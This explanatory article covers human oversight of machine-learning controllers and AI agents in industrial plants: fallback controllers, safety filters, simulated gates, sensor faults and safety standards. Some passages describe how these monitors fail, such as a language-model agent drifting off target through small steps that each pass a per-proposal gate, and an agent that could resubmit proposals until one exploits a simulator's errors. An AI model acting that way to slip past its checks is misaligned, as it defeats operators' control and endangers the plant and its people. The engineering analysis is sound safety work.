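# Human oversight of industrial AI whose behaviour cannot be fully predicted: control guarantees, operator trust and worker monitoring

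## What AI controls in a plant, and why its behaviour cannot be fully predicted

Human oversight of industrial AI consists of the technical limits, approval procedures and supervision that people use to keep control of machine-learning software that acts on physical equipment. It is part of process control, the branch of engineering that keeps temperatures, pressures, flows and purities near chosen values in refineries, chemical plants and factories. Digital automation in these places is about fifty years old. Vimal Kapur, chief executive of the automation supplier Honeywell Technologies, estimates that refineries, hospitals and data centres already run themselves "maybe 95%", while a person handles the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

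Most plant automation is conventional and follows rules that engineers wrote and other engineers can read. A learned controller follows a rule produced by training on data or in simulation. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to read plant data, make decisions and act through tools or setpoints (the target values for control loops). Both now have some control over settings that operators or conventional software used to choose, and nobody can list in advance everything either will do.

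### From the valve to the control room

One example is a steel tank in which two liquids react at 150 °C. Steam in a jacket around the tank heats it, and cold water in a coil cools it. The reaction also gives off heat, so if the tank gets too hot, the reaction speeds up and heats it further. The instruments form the bottom level of the control structure: a thermometer, pressure and level gauges, and the valves that admit feed, steam and cooling water.

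A PID controller links one measurement to one valve. It subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint to get an error, e, and computes the opening of the steam valve, u, from three terms:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. Once an engineer has set the three constants, anyone can calculate what the valve will do for a given temperature record. The method's weakness is that each loop handles only one measurement. Extra feed raises the level in the tank and also cools it, but the temperature loop reacts only after the measured temperature has fallen.

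Model predictive control (MPC) handles such couplings. It uses a model of the plant to forecast temperature, pressure and level over, say, the next twenty minutes for different sequences of control moves. It rejects sequences that would take any forecast value outside its limits and selects the one with the lowest score from the rest. The score is typically the squared distance from the setpoints plus a penalty on large moves. MPC then carries out only the first move, measures again and replans. In most plants it adjusts the setpoints of the PID loops, which move the valves. Engineers often class it as "advanced process control" (APC).

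Engineers may fix the 150 °C target in a recipe, or a real-time optimiser may recalculate it every hour or so from prices, feed quality and energy costs. At 153 °C the tank might make more product per hour, but it might also make more by-product and use more steam. Operators in the control room watch all of this, answer alarms, manage start-ups and shutdowns, and switch loops to manual when automatic control works badly. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, Colin Hams, who manages Honeywell's newest control-room product, says that control systems handle steady conditions well but plants still rely on human expertise for the rest.

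The safety instrumented system is separate from this stack and has its own thermometer, logic and valves. If its thermometer reads 170 °C, it shuts off feed and steam and fully opens the cooling water, whatever commands the other layers send.

AI is used at several levels of the control stack. At the lowest level, it sets valves directly. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller sets two valves on a distillation column. Operators previously set them by hand because neither PID nor advanced process control (APC) could control them, according to Yokogawa (2023), the Japanese automation company that supplied the controller. At a higher level, AI helps to optimise operating conditions. In the United Arab Emirates, the plastics producer Borouge International runs an AI-enabled real-time optimiser across 20 furnaces and three ethane crackers, the units that break ethane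 down into the raw material for plastics. The system analyses more than 2,500 parameters a minute, according to WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026). AI agents mostly work at the operator's level, where they look for abnormal conditions and recommend a response or carry it out.

Plants have more reason to keep the safety instrumented system conventional than any other layer. In Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, which runs the Yokkaichi plant, said that the AI there "was never the only safety barrier".

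### Five sources of unpredictability

The PID formula fits on one line, but a learned rule may consist of thousands or millions of numbers, none of which has a meaning that an engineer can look up. Yokogawa's controller comes from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions in a simulated plant, receives a score for each result from a formula that engineers wrote, and adjusts its rule until the scores rise. Staff at Yokkaichi told the company, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, that the controller sometimes works the valves in ways that humans would never think of. They meant this as praise and said that people can learn from watching it, but it also describes behaviour that nobody predicted. Control Global reported that when engineers on the project found the model's behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training, though such a review covers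 only the behaviour that engineers happen to see.

Conditions in a plant also drift from those in training, a problem known as distribution shift. If the reactor's controller learned with one lot of catalyst and the next lot is a fifth more active, the steam flow that used to hold 150 °C will overheat the tank, and a rule that fitted the old lot may cut the steam too late. Tool wear causes the same problem for a learned controller in a machine shop, because a high spindle load that meant hard metal during training now means a blunt edge. The Yokkaichi controller has coped with outdoor temperatures that vary by about 40 °C over the year and with daily changes in feed composition. This is good evidence that it can handle weather and ordinary feed variation at that one column, but weak evidence that it can handle a contaminated feed or a failing pump if neither occurred in those years. Yokogawa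 claims only that such controllers can handle new situations "to a certain extent".

A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An agent given the same alarms twice, such as falling coolant flow and rising temperature, may therefore propose starting the standby pump the first time and cutting the feed the second. Either response might be defensible, but it is harder for an operator to rehearse for both than for one. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording or order of the alarms may still change the answer.

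A retrained version of the reactor's controller may save steam on average and yet respond more slowly than the old one to a cold feed in January. A good operating record therefore applies only to the version that produced it, and Yokogawa's two accounts of Yokkaichi are hard to reconcile on whether the version changed. In its 2023 announcement, the company listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In its later case study, it wrote that a new and more stable version began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the later account is right, the 35-day test and the year of operation that followed it tested different models. The plant's staff say that they can return to the current model if its successor fails, and engineers can also test each new version before it enters service.

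Controllers that work well alone may interfere with each other when they run together. Suppose a learned controller uses the steam valve to hold the reactor at 150 °C, while a separate optimiser lowers the pressure in the plant's steam main to save fuel. When the pressure drops, the controller opens the valve wider. When the optimiser restores the pressure, the reactor overheats and the controller closes the valve. This cycle can repeat even though each system passed its own tests. A less visible problem of this kind could arise with Honeywell's new platform, which can automatically replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value, Control Global reported. Every control loop that uses the sensor then acts on the calculated value, so a wrong estimate would spread to controllers that are working as intended.

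### Unpredictable in detail, bounded in range

It does not follow that such software might do anything at all. If the learned rule proposes a valve opening π(x) when the plant is in state x, a line of conventional code can pass on

u = min(u_max, max(u_min, π(x)))

With limits of 20% and 60%, the valve stays between them however strange the rule is. Nobody can predict where in that range the valve will be at a given time, but many purposes don't require that prediction. The Yokkaichi controller works this way, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) still active. Staff there say the model operates within plus or minus 5% of the target liquid level, and they would like to narrow that to about 2%.

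However, limiting a controller's actions is weaker protection than limiting their results. A steam valve open to 60% is harmless while the cooling works, but may ruin the batch or do worse once the cooling has failed. To keep the temperature itself within limits, engineers need a way to predict an action's effects and an alternative to use if necessary. Runtime assurance is designed to do this by checking an untrusted controller while it runs and correcting or replacing it before the plant breaks a limit, often by switching to a simpler, well-understood fallback controller. Limits also protect only the quantities that somebody thought to limit. For example, a valve kept between 20% and 60% open can still move a thousand times a day and wear out.

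For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a fixed list of permitted responses. Honeywell's platform uses a small language model to turn a plant's written procedures into automated work instructions. Hams told Control Global that the platform does not generate these at runtime, because AI can be "flawed and hallucinating problems". The plant's own experts verify every situation before operators can use it. This removes much of the random variation from the response, but does less to make the diagnosis reliable. If the system diagnoses a faulty thermometer when the tank really is overheating, it will select the wrong remedy, and checking that remedy beforehand cannot catch the error.

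### In the loop, on the loop and in control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or carry out each action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Yokkaichi plant moved from the first arrangement to the second. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. The company then let the software move the valves, with operators able to stop it and go back to conventional control.

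A single product can mix the two arrangements. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, Graeme Laycock, who directs user experience for Honeywell's process automation business, said that the new platform makes the changes a user has approved and lets users pause it and review what it is about to do. "In any case, the operator is still in control," he added. Hams, speaking at the same conference, described the automatic replacement of sensor readings as closed-loop, autonomous action. The two descriptions are consistent if only some actions need approval, so a plant manager can learn little from the product's label and needs to know the arrangement for each action.

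Neither phrase establishes that the person has meaningful control. Meaningful control requires knowing what the system is doing and why it matters, and having enough time to act, the authority to act, and a means of intervention that works. Time is the easiest of these to measure. The process safety time is the interval between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. Suppose the reactor's cooling fails and the tank becomes dangerous six minutes later. An operator who gets an alarm after four minutes and needs three to diagnose it is on the loop but has no meaningful control over the outcome, so the safety instrumented system has to prevent the accident. AI can also give operators more time. In trials at Chevron and TotalEnergies, a Honeywell advisory product predicted alarm incidents 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial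 Operations Technology* (2026).

The authority to stop the AI is easy to overlook, because on paper everyone has it. In Yokogawa's case study, a member of the production team recalled that operators telephoned him several times during the 35-day test at Yokkaichi to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They had the means to stop it but were evidently less sure that the decision was theirs. In a fault with a process safety time of six minutes, a phone call uses up time they need to respond.

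### How far deployment has gone by late 2026

Yokkaichi has an unusually long public record of a learned controller running a chemical process. Yokogawa and the plant's owner began the project in August 2020. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had been adjusting its two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The team built a simulator from plant data to train the controller. (Engineers call such a simulator a digital twin if they keep it updated with data from the plant.) From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after about another year of operation. Sakura told Control Global that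 by 2026 it had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model.

The companies report 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement, the baseline is the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole site's consumption. All of these results come from the supplier and its customer, but a system that has spent four years in production is hard to dismiss as a demonstration. The main limitation is that it controls only two valves on one column, which ENEOS selected because it had a clear control problem and useful data. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. In 2023 ENEOS planned to look at other processes and plants, but Sakura's account three years later still centres on the same tower.

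A trial at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi gave AI a wider task, but the public knows much less about it. In January 2026 Borouge, the petrochemical company that runs the site and is now part of Borouge International, announced that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" with Honeywell in a live production environment, after trials in 2025. *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives the clearest account of what the AI could do, from Honeywell's side. It reports that an agent identified abnormal situations and corrected them with minimal operator oversight, and describes this as a step from informing the operator to running a closed-loop operation. The agent was therefore handling unsteady conditions, which is the operator's job.

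Borouge's announcement, Ford's article and the product launch by Honeywell (2026) that followed in June do not specify any of the abnormal situations. The companies also left out how long the agent ran, how many situations it corrected, which valves or setpoints it could change and how often an operator stepped in. Two agents that Honeywell tried out at another site, ADNOC Gas, give some idea of the range. One looks for frozen or drifting sensors whose readings stay within normal limits and so raise no alarm, and the other searches historical data for unusual patterns across connected equipment. It is not public whether the Ruwais agent faced the same kinds of fault.

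The most widely repeated figures from Ruwais are a 20% gain in efficiency, a 20% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in operating costs. These are the companies' estimates of what autonomous operation might achieve, and nobody has published measured results. Borouge said the results "indicate the potential" for efficiency gains of "up to" 20% and savings of "up to" 15%. In June Honeywell said that its new platform, Experion Cognition, "brings autonomous control rooms into production", and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of the year. But in November WAM still described the Ruwais project as a completed proof of concept and as progress towards an AI-driven control room, and repeated the same figures as potential gains.

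Honeywell's executives are often more cautious than its launch material. Hams said that process control is in the "very early adoption stages" of AI. Forge Cognition, the company's platform for buildings, has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, had not made the autonomous mode available when the platform launched in October 2026. He expected people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three more years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Honeywell is showing this restraint even in office buildings, where mistakes do less harm than in a petrochemical complex. Kapur said in April that the company would probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous".

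AI is used similarly outside Honeywell, though the evidence is limited. The trade publication TechTarget concluded in 2026 that industrial agents control equipment less than they coordinate work, such as routing a repair, checking whether a part is in stock or flagging a case for human review. It also reported that their use in production remains limited, citing a qualitative study from the same year. That study is probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. Production use reached only levels 1 to 3 on a six-level maturity scale, and people at four of the companies described more advanced abilities that were still experimental. The paper attributes this gap to the difficulty of verifying what agents do and the lack of an established way to qualify them for production.

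The interviews, however, concerned agents that help to write software, so they support the claim about control rooms only by analogy. Companies that hesitate to let an agent change code, which they can test and roll back, have more reason to hesitate to let one operate a valve. None of these sources gives the number of plants that let an AI agent change setpoints without approval. Ruwais is the most prominent case, and by November 2026 its owner had not announced that the agent was in routine use.

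## Limits that hold while the AI is running: fallback controllers, safety filters and simulated checks

Software that must keep a temperature within limits, and not just the valve that affects it, has to estimate where the controller's actions are taking the plant and intervene early enough. It can hand the plant to a simpler controller (the Simplex architecture), alter individual actions (a safety filter) or test each proposed action on a model of the plant first (a simulated trial). None of these methods explains the rule the controller has learned, and any proof applies to the parts around that rule.

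### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarised it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In a plant, the fallback controller provides the safety and the learned controller provides the features. A monitor reads the state of the plant at every control step and connects one of the two controllers to the valves.

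The monitor has to switch before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose the batch in the 150 °C reactor spoils above 165 °C, and that the fallback, by opening the cooling water, can reduce the rate of temperature rise by 1 °C per minute every minute. If the temperature is T and it is rising at r degrees a minute, it will climb a further r²/2 degrees before it turns. The fallback can save the batch only if

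T + r²/2 ≤ 165

If the fallback takes over when the tank is at 160 °C, the temperature will peak at 164.5 °C if it is rising by 3 °C a minute and at 168 °C if it is rising by 4 °C a minute. In the second case, the tank is still below its limit when the fallback takes over, but the fallback can no longer stop it from exceeding that limit.

A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the plant back. The monitor must keep the plant in the part of that region where recovery breaks no limit on the way, and it must allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every half minute, the tank warming by 3 °C a minute already needs the fallback, because another half minute would add 1.5 °C and take the peak to 166 °C. A more careful design would assume the fastest rise that the valves permit during that half minute. Once the fallback has cooled the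 tank well below the switching point, the monitor can return control to the AI.

Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the fallback, so they can install a retrained controller without redoing the proof. This partly solves the problem that a good operating record applies to only one version of the controller. The new version may trigger the fallback more often, which reduces production but not safety.

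The hard part is finding the region. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that an estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the monitor switch to the fallback earlier than it needs to, so the better controller is used less. They calculate regions for several fallback controllers at the design stage and let the monitor choose among them according to conditions. They tested this in simulation and on hardware, using a path-following robot whose controller had learned by imitation. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 at worst, so computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle in a plant, where control steps last seconds or minutes. Keeping the region accurate may well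 be an obstacle, because a reactor's ability to recover changes with the catalyst, the temperature of the cooling water and the dirt on the coil.

The Simplex pattern is well established in aerospace, and designers now apply it to AI agents. In *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering and operations work, learned agents make proposals, a rules engine monitors them, and validated conventional software is the fallback. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also use Simplex as the layer that protects a system while it runs. They argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the complete system will fail safely.

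Some plants have no obvious fallback. If the AI at Yokkaichi stops, an operator probably has to set the column's two valves by hand, so the protection there depends on the operator taking over. But a fallback only has to keep the plant safe, even if the product is poor. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered national edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists switching off the power as a possible backup action. Cutting the power would suit many machines, but in a reactor that makes its own heat it could stop the cooling pump, so engineers have to work out the safe action for each plant.

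### A filter on the rate of approach

Simplex takes control away from the AI entirely. A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and changes its action only as far as necessary. To build one, engineers define a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive when the plant is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but no faster than α times whatever margin is left. A function that can support this rule throughout the plant's operating range is a control barrier function.

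Take a second, hotter reactor with a limit of 180 °C, so that h = 180 − T. The temperature is now 172 °C, which leaves a margin of 8 °C. If α is 0.5 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 × 8 = 4 °C a minute, so the temperature may rise by at most 4 °C a minute. If the learned controller proposes an action that would raise it by 6 °C a minute, the filter cuts the rise to 4. A proposal of 3 passes unchanged. The allowance falls to 2 °C a minute at 176 °C and to half a degree at 179 °C. Even if the controller always presses for the maximum, the margin after t minutes is

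h(t) = 8 e^(−0.5t)

This comes to 2.9 °C after two minutes and 0.7 °C after five, and it never reaches zero. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out the general result that a plant that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0 as long as the filter enforces the condition.

The filter also needs a model to convert a permitted rate of rise into a valve position. Suppose that with the steam valve u per cent open, the temperature in the present state changes by −3 + 0.15u degrees a minute. The AI's proposal was 60%, which gives the rise of 6 °C. The filter looks for the permitted opening closest to it:

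minimise (u − 60)² subject to −3 + 0.15u ≤ 4

The answer is about 46.7%. With several valves, the same calculation finds the nearest permitted combination.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. With α at 0.1, the reactor at 172 °C could warm by only 0.8 °C a minute, and the filter would slow many harmless heat-ups. With α at 2, it could warm by 16 °C a minute, which leaves most of the slowing to the last moment, when a real steam jacket may respond too slowly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes an equivalent setting for controllers that act in discrete steps. At 1, the filter checks only that the next state is safe, and as the setting approaches 0, it intervenes earlier and more gently.

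The proof holds only if, in every state that matters, the equipment can carry out at least one action that meets the condition. Suppose the hotter reactor is at 179 °C and its reaction raises the temperature by 1 °C a minute even with the steam shut and the cooling fully open. The filter permits a rise of only 0.5 °C a minute, which no valve position can achieve, so the calculation has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that identify in advance where a solution exists within the actuators' limits. The tests cover linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. A reaction that accelerates as it heats up is not linear, and Jäger and colleagues call it an open problem to build a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited inputs.

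Filters can also cause problems without breaking any safety limit. Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the boundary may turn the filter on and off repeatedly, which makes the valve chatter and wear. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how adding a filter can introduce resting points and repeating cycles, even when the original controller would have steered the system to its target. In a plant, the AI might keep pushing in one direction while the filter cancels the push, leaving the temperature at the wrong value for hours with no alarm.

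Where engineers lack an accurate plant model, they can train the filter too. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulated a polymerisation reactor that gives off heat and trained controllers on records of its past operation. A second neural network scored every possible action in the current state, and the software shifted each proposed action towards a better score. The combination stayed stable during start-up and product changes in both directions, and could outperform conventional control. But the team did not train the scoring network to satisfy a formal stability condition, so the tests do not guarantee how the reactor would behave in states they did not cover.

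These methods can also be combined. TR 5469 notes that barrier functions tend to be conservative and do not actively bring a plant back from the edge of its safe operating region, and suggests using them to trigger a switch to a conventional stabilising controller. The barrier function then serves as the monitor in a Simplex arrangement.

### Trying each proposal in simulation

An AI agent that changes setpoints every few minutes leaves time for a fuller check. Before the plant receives a proposal, software can copy the plant's current state into a simulator, apply the proposal there and check for problems. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, measured the effects of such a gate. Rosenthal, an independent researcher working alone, published the study in July and ran it entirely in simulation, on one standard model of a distillation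 column. The results are unusually detailed, though, and several contradicted Rosenthal's predictions.

The simulated column has 40 stages and separates two liquids. The target is a top product that is 99% lighter liquid and a bottom product that is 1% lighter liquid. The two purities are tightly coupled, so correcting one tends to disturb the other. Rosenthal compared four configurations using the same column, level control and disturbances.

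| Configuration | Who or what chooses the purity setpoints | What carries them out | Simulated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Fixed by the operator | PID | No |
| C1 | Fixed by the operator | MPC | No |
| C2 | Language-model agent, every five minutes | MPC | No |
| C3 | The same agent | MPC | Yes |

The difference between C1 and C2 gives the effect of the agent, and the difference between C2 and C3 gives the effect of the gate. The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight language model. The model only proposes two purity targets. Fixed rules reject nonsensical pairs, and the MPC moves the valves.

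In C3, the gate simulates the next 30 minutes under each proposal, with the MPC running normally and the feed disturbance held at its current value. It checks the forecast against nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid held in the condenser and reboiler, physically possible compositions and flows, and actuator ranges. If the forecast breaks any constraint, the gate blocks the proposal, keeps the last target it accepted, and records which constraint failed and by how much. It also blocks the proposal if the simulation fails. The gate contains no learned component, so anyone with the simulator and the list of constraints can reproduce each decision.

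Without the gate, the agent was much better than MPC at one task and much worse at another. Rosenthal scored each run by how far the purities strayed from target and for how long, then compared the 95th percentile of these errors across 16 operating points away from normal conditions. When the column had to reach its targets from a starting state that did not suit those conditions, the agent's error was 58.6, against 162.1 for MPC. The MPC relies on a linear approximation that fits poorly there, and the agent could choose intermediate targets. When the column was already on target and had to reject a disturbance in the feed, the agent's error was 3.90, about ten times MPC's 0.38.

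Neither ratio can be assumed to hold for other plants or models. With a second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, the error in rejecting disturbances was only about 1.7 to 2 times that of MPC. That model completed just 33 of 800 runs in the target-reaching task, too few to confirm the agent's advantage. About 416 of DeepSeek's 800 runs in that task broke down. If these were excluded from the comparison, as a run that ended early was elsewhere in the study, the agent's advantage applies only to the roughly half of runs that did not break down. Rosenthal compared the agent only with a linear MPC, and a nonlinear one might have matched the agent.

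The gate's benefit was clearest when the agent adopted a drifted purity as its new target. At one operating point, this happened in six of ten runs after feed rose by 20% and the bottom product drifted off its specification. The column followed each new target, the agent reset the target to match the column, and the error grew. The gate cut the worst error at that operating point from 11.46 to 0.77. At a second operating point, where the top product drifted in the same way, it cut the worst error from 9.48 to 0.60.

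The gate contained the drift but did not undo it, and no run that Rosenthal examined returned to specification within the hour. The agent's first small retreats from the specification each produced a safe 30-minute forecast, so the gate accepted them. It checked each proposal separately, so it did not simulate the dangerous sequence of retreats. When a forecast broke a limit, the gate kept the last accepted target, which was already off specification. Adding one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt eliminated the failure in all ten repeat runs and left an error of about 0.13, smaller than the gate's. Once somebody has diagnosed a failure, such a fix is simpler and better than the gate, which is meant for failures that nobody has diagnosed yet.

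Most of the gate's interventions had a different cause. In the main statistical test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the forecast purity of the top product exceeded its upper limit of 99%. The specification was also exactly 99%, and after several kinds of disturbance the MPC settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above it. This ordinary control offset was far larger than the gate's numerical tolerance, so the gate counted the forecast as a violation even when the agent had proposed the specification itself. At one operating point where the agent had otherwise behaved well, the gate rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs. Every run ended immediately because there was no earlier target to fall back on.

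Some of the 534 blocks were still useful, because a poorly drawn limit can catch a poor proposal. Of all 590 blocks, 318 replaced a worse target with the specification, 221 replaced the specification with itself and 51 ended the run. The 318 overlap with the 534. In three of the five scenarios at normal conditions, the gate blocked 110 of 120 proposals and in effect removed the agent from the control loop. The column's error was then equal to or lower than it was with the agent in charge. Rosenthal's first recommendation is to set the target slightly inside the limit, by an amount based on the offset that the controller normally leaves. That seems right, but nobody has yet rerun the experiment to test it.

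The experiment also made forecasting easier for the gate than it would be in a real plant. The gate used a copy of the equations that simulated the plant, so its model was perfect apart from later disturbances. In the logs, it caught every violation in its own forecasts, which Rosenthal says is true by construction. A real plant differs from its digital twin, and the difference can grow over a 30-minute forecast. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned simulators, describes how such errors accumulate and how software that searches for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. An agent allowed to resubmit proposals until one passed could end up selecting proposals whose harm the twin fails to predict. Rosenthal's gate reduces this risk by keeping an earlier target instead of asking for another proposal.

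A more rigorous check would use reachability analysis to calculate every state the plant could reach, given the uncertainty in its feed and its model, and would accept a proposal only if all of those states were safe. Jäger and colleagues report that the calculated set tends to grow as the forecast lengthens, so the check blocks harmless actions, and that exact methods are usually too slow to run during control. A check that forecasts thirty minutes ahead every five minutes has more time to compute than one on a robot, but a large plant also has far more variables.

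### When the guarantee rests on a false reading

Any guarantee from these methods assumes that the plant model is correct, the sensors are accurate, the actuators work and the list of hazards is complete. The example of the hotter reactor can show what happens when each assumption fails.

Suppose a fresh lot of catalyst makes the temperature rise 1 °C a minute faster than the filter's model predicts. At 172 °C the filter permits a rise of 4 °C a minute, but the tank warms by 5 °C. If the AI keeps raising the temperature as fast as the filter allows, the tank passes 180 °C after a little over three minutes and levels off at 182 °C, where the cooling the filter requires balances the error. Engineers who know that their model may be wrong by that much can set the filter's limit at 178 °C, and the temperature then levels off at 180 °C. The lower limit preserves the guarantee but narrows the operating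 range, and it works only if someone has estimated how large the error can be.

Actuators fail more simply. If the steam valve sticks at 60%, the filter may correctly command 46.7% at every step without any effect. Simplex is also vulnerable because its fallback may depend on a cooling valve that has hardly moved for months and could stick. A temperature filter doesn't protect against rising pressure from a blocked vent, so each hazard needs its own function h or its own constraint.

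A false sensor reading is worse because it can make the AI and its safeguard fail together, even when all the software works as designed. Suppose the thermometer freezes at 172 °C while the setpoint is 175 °C. The learned controller keeps proposing more steam because the reading stays below the setpoint. The filter uses the same reading, so it calculates a margin of 8 °C every time and keeps permitting a rise of 4 °C a minute. The tank passes its 180 °C limit after two minutes and, at that rate, would reach 192 °C after five. A Simplex monitor using this thermometer would also miss the rise, since a constant 172 °C looks like a steady plant. A simulated trial would start from the wrong state and produce a reassuring forecast.

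Adding two more thermometers of the same type helps if one breaks by chance, but it helps less if all three sit in the same pocket of stagnant liquid or run the same faulty software. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensing over plain duplicates. For the reactor, a monitor could estimate the heat balance from the flow and warming of the cooling water, and give control to the fallback when that estimate disagrees with the thermometer. According to *GURU*, operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants shows that software faults shared by identical copies are the main cause of simultaneous failures, and the established defence is diversity of design. The same reasoning applies to simulators. If engineers train a controller in a digital twin that overstates the cooling and then check its proposals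 in the same twin, the check will miss the actions that exploit the error.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that each learned component come with written assumptions about matters such as sensor quality and operating conditions, and report an unknown or degraded status when those assumptions no longer hold. A monitor can then withdraw the AI's authority before the temperature itself becomes abnormal, but only if somebody wrote down the assumption that failed.

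### Why the safety instrumented system stays

The safety instrumented system makes fewer assumptions while it runs, because it does not forecast anything or use the AI's thermometer. If the hotter reactor has a separate trip at 185 °C, the frozen sensor leads to a shutdown after about three and a quarter minutes instead of an uncontrolled rise. Engineers need a model to choose 185 °C, and the trip must leave enough of the process safety time for the valves to close and the tank to cool. But they can do that work once, in advance, and then test the trip by heating its thermometer and watching the valves.

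Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such protection. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL). The level corresponds to the average probability that the function fails when needed, if it is needed no more than once a year, or to the rate of dangerous failures per hour, if it acts more often or continuously.

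| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Equivalent | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Fails at most 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Fails at most 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fails at most 1 time in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Fails at most 1 time in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

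The figures apply to the whole chain from sensor through logic to valve, and the level a chain reaches depends heavily on how often staff test it. If a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and staff test it every year, the chance that it is faulty when needed is roughly 0.01 × ½ = 0.005, which is in the band for SIL 2. If they test it only every four years, the chance rises to 0.02, which is in the band for SIL 1.

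Engineers can make this calculation because they know how valves and relays fail and how often. Software fails when particular conditions expose a design mistake, not because it wears out, so functional-safety standards require engineers to specify, review and test it in prescribed ways. A learned controller has no complete specification to review, since its behaviour comes largely from data. Statistical testing before use can supply some evidence, but the rarer the permitted failure, the more testing engineers need. At SIL 3 they would have to show fewer than one failure in 1,000 emergencies, for a plant that may have one emergency in a decade.

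An AI can make a plant more dangerous even when the safety system is separate from it. Suppose a trip fails on 0.5% of demands. If the old controls let the reactor reach the trip point once in ten years, the controls and trip fail together about once in 2,000 years. If a learned controller runs closer to the limit to save steam and reaches the trip point once a year, the controller and trip fail together about once in 200 years. The plant is then ten times more dangerous, although the safety system is unchanged and still meets SIL 2. Runtime limits on the AI reduce how often the plant needs the trip, so they are useful here even when they do not qualify for a SIL of their own.

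A safety instrumented system also protects only against the hazards it was designed for, and a shutdown can be costly or introduce risks of its own. The system is also poorly suited to keeping a product within specification. These limitations are reasons to add filters, gates and fallback controllers, but weak reasons to let any of them replace the trip.

### What the standards say about AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (January 2024), is the main international guidance on combining AI with functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that engineers use to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not set requirements. The report also states that established functional-safety standards did not address AI at the time, and that some explicitly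 forbade it.

TR 5469 offers an example classification that combines the role of the AI with how well engineers can assess the technology. By role, it distinguishes four main levels:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety-related system while it operates. A1 allows it to make automated decisions, while A2 covers uses such as diagnostics.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop the safety-related system.
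- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient separation and control of its behaviour.

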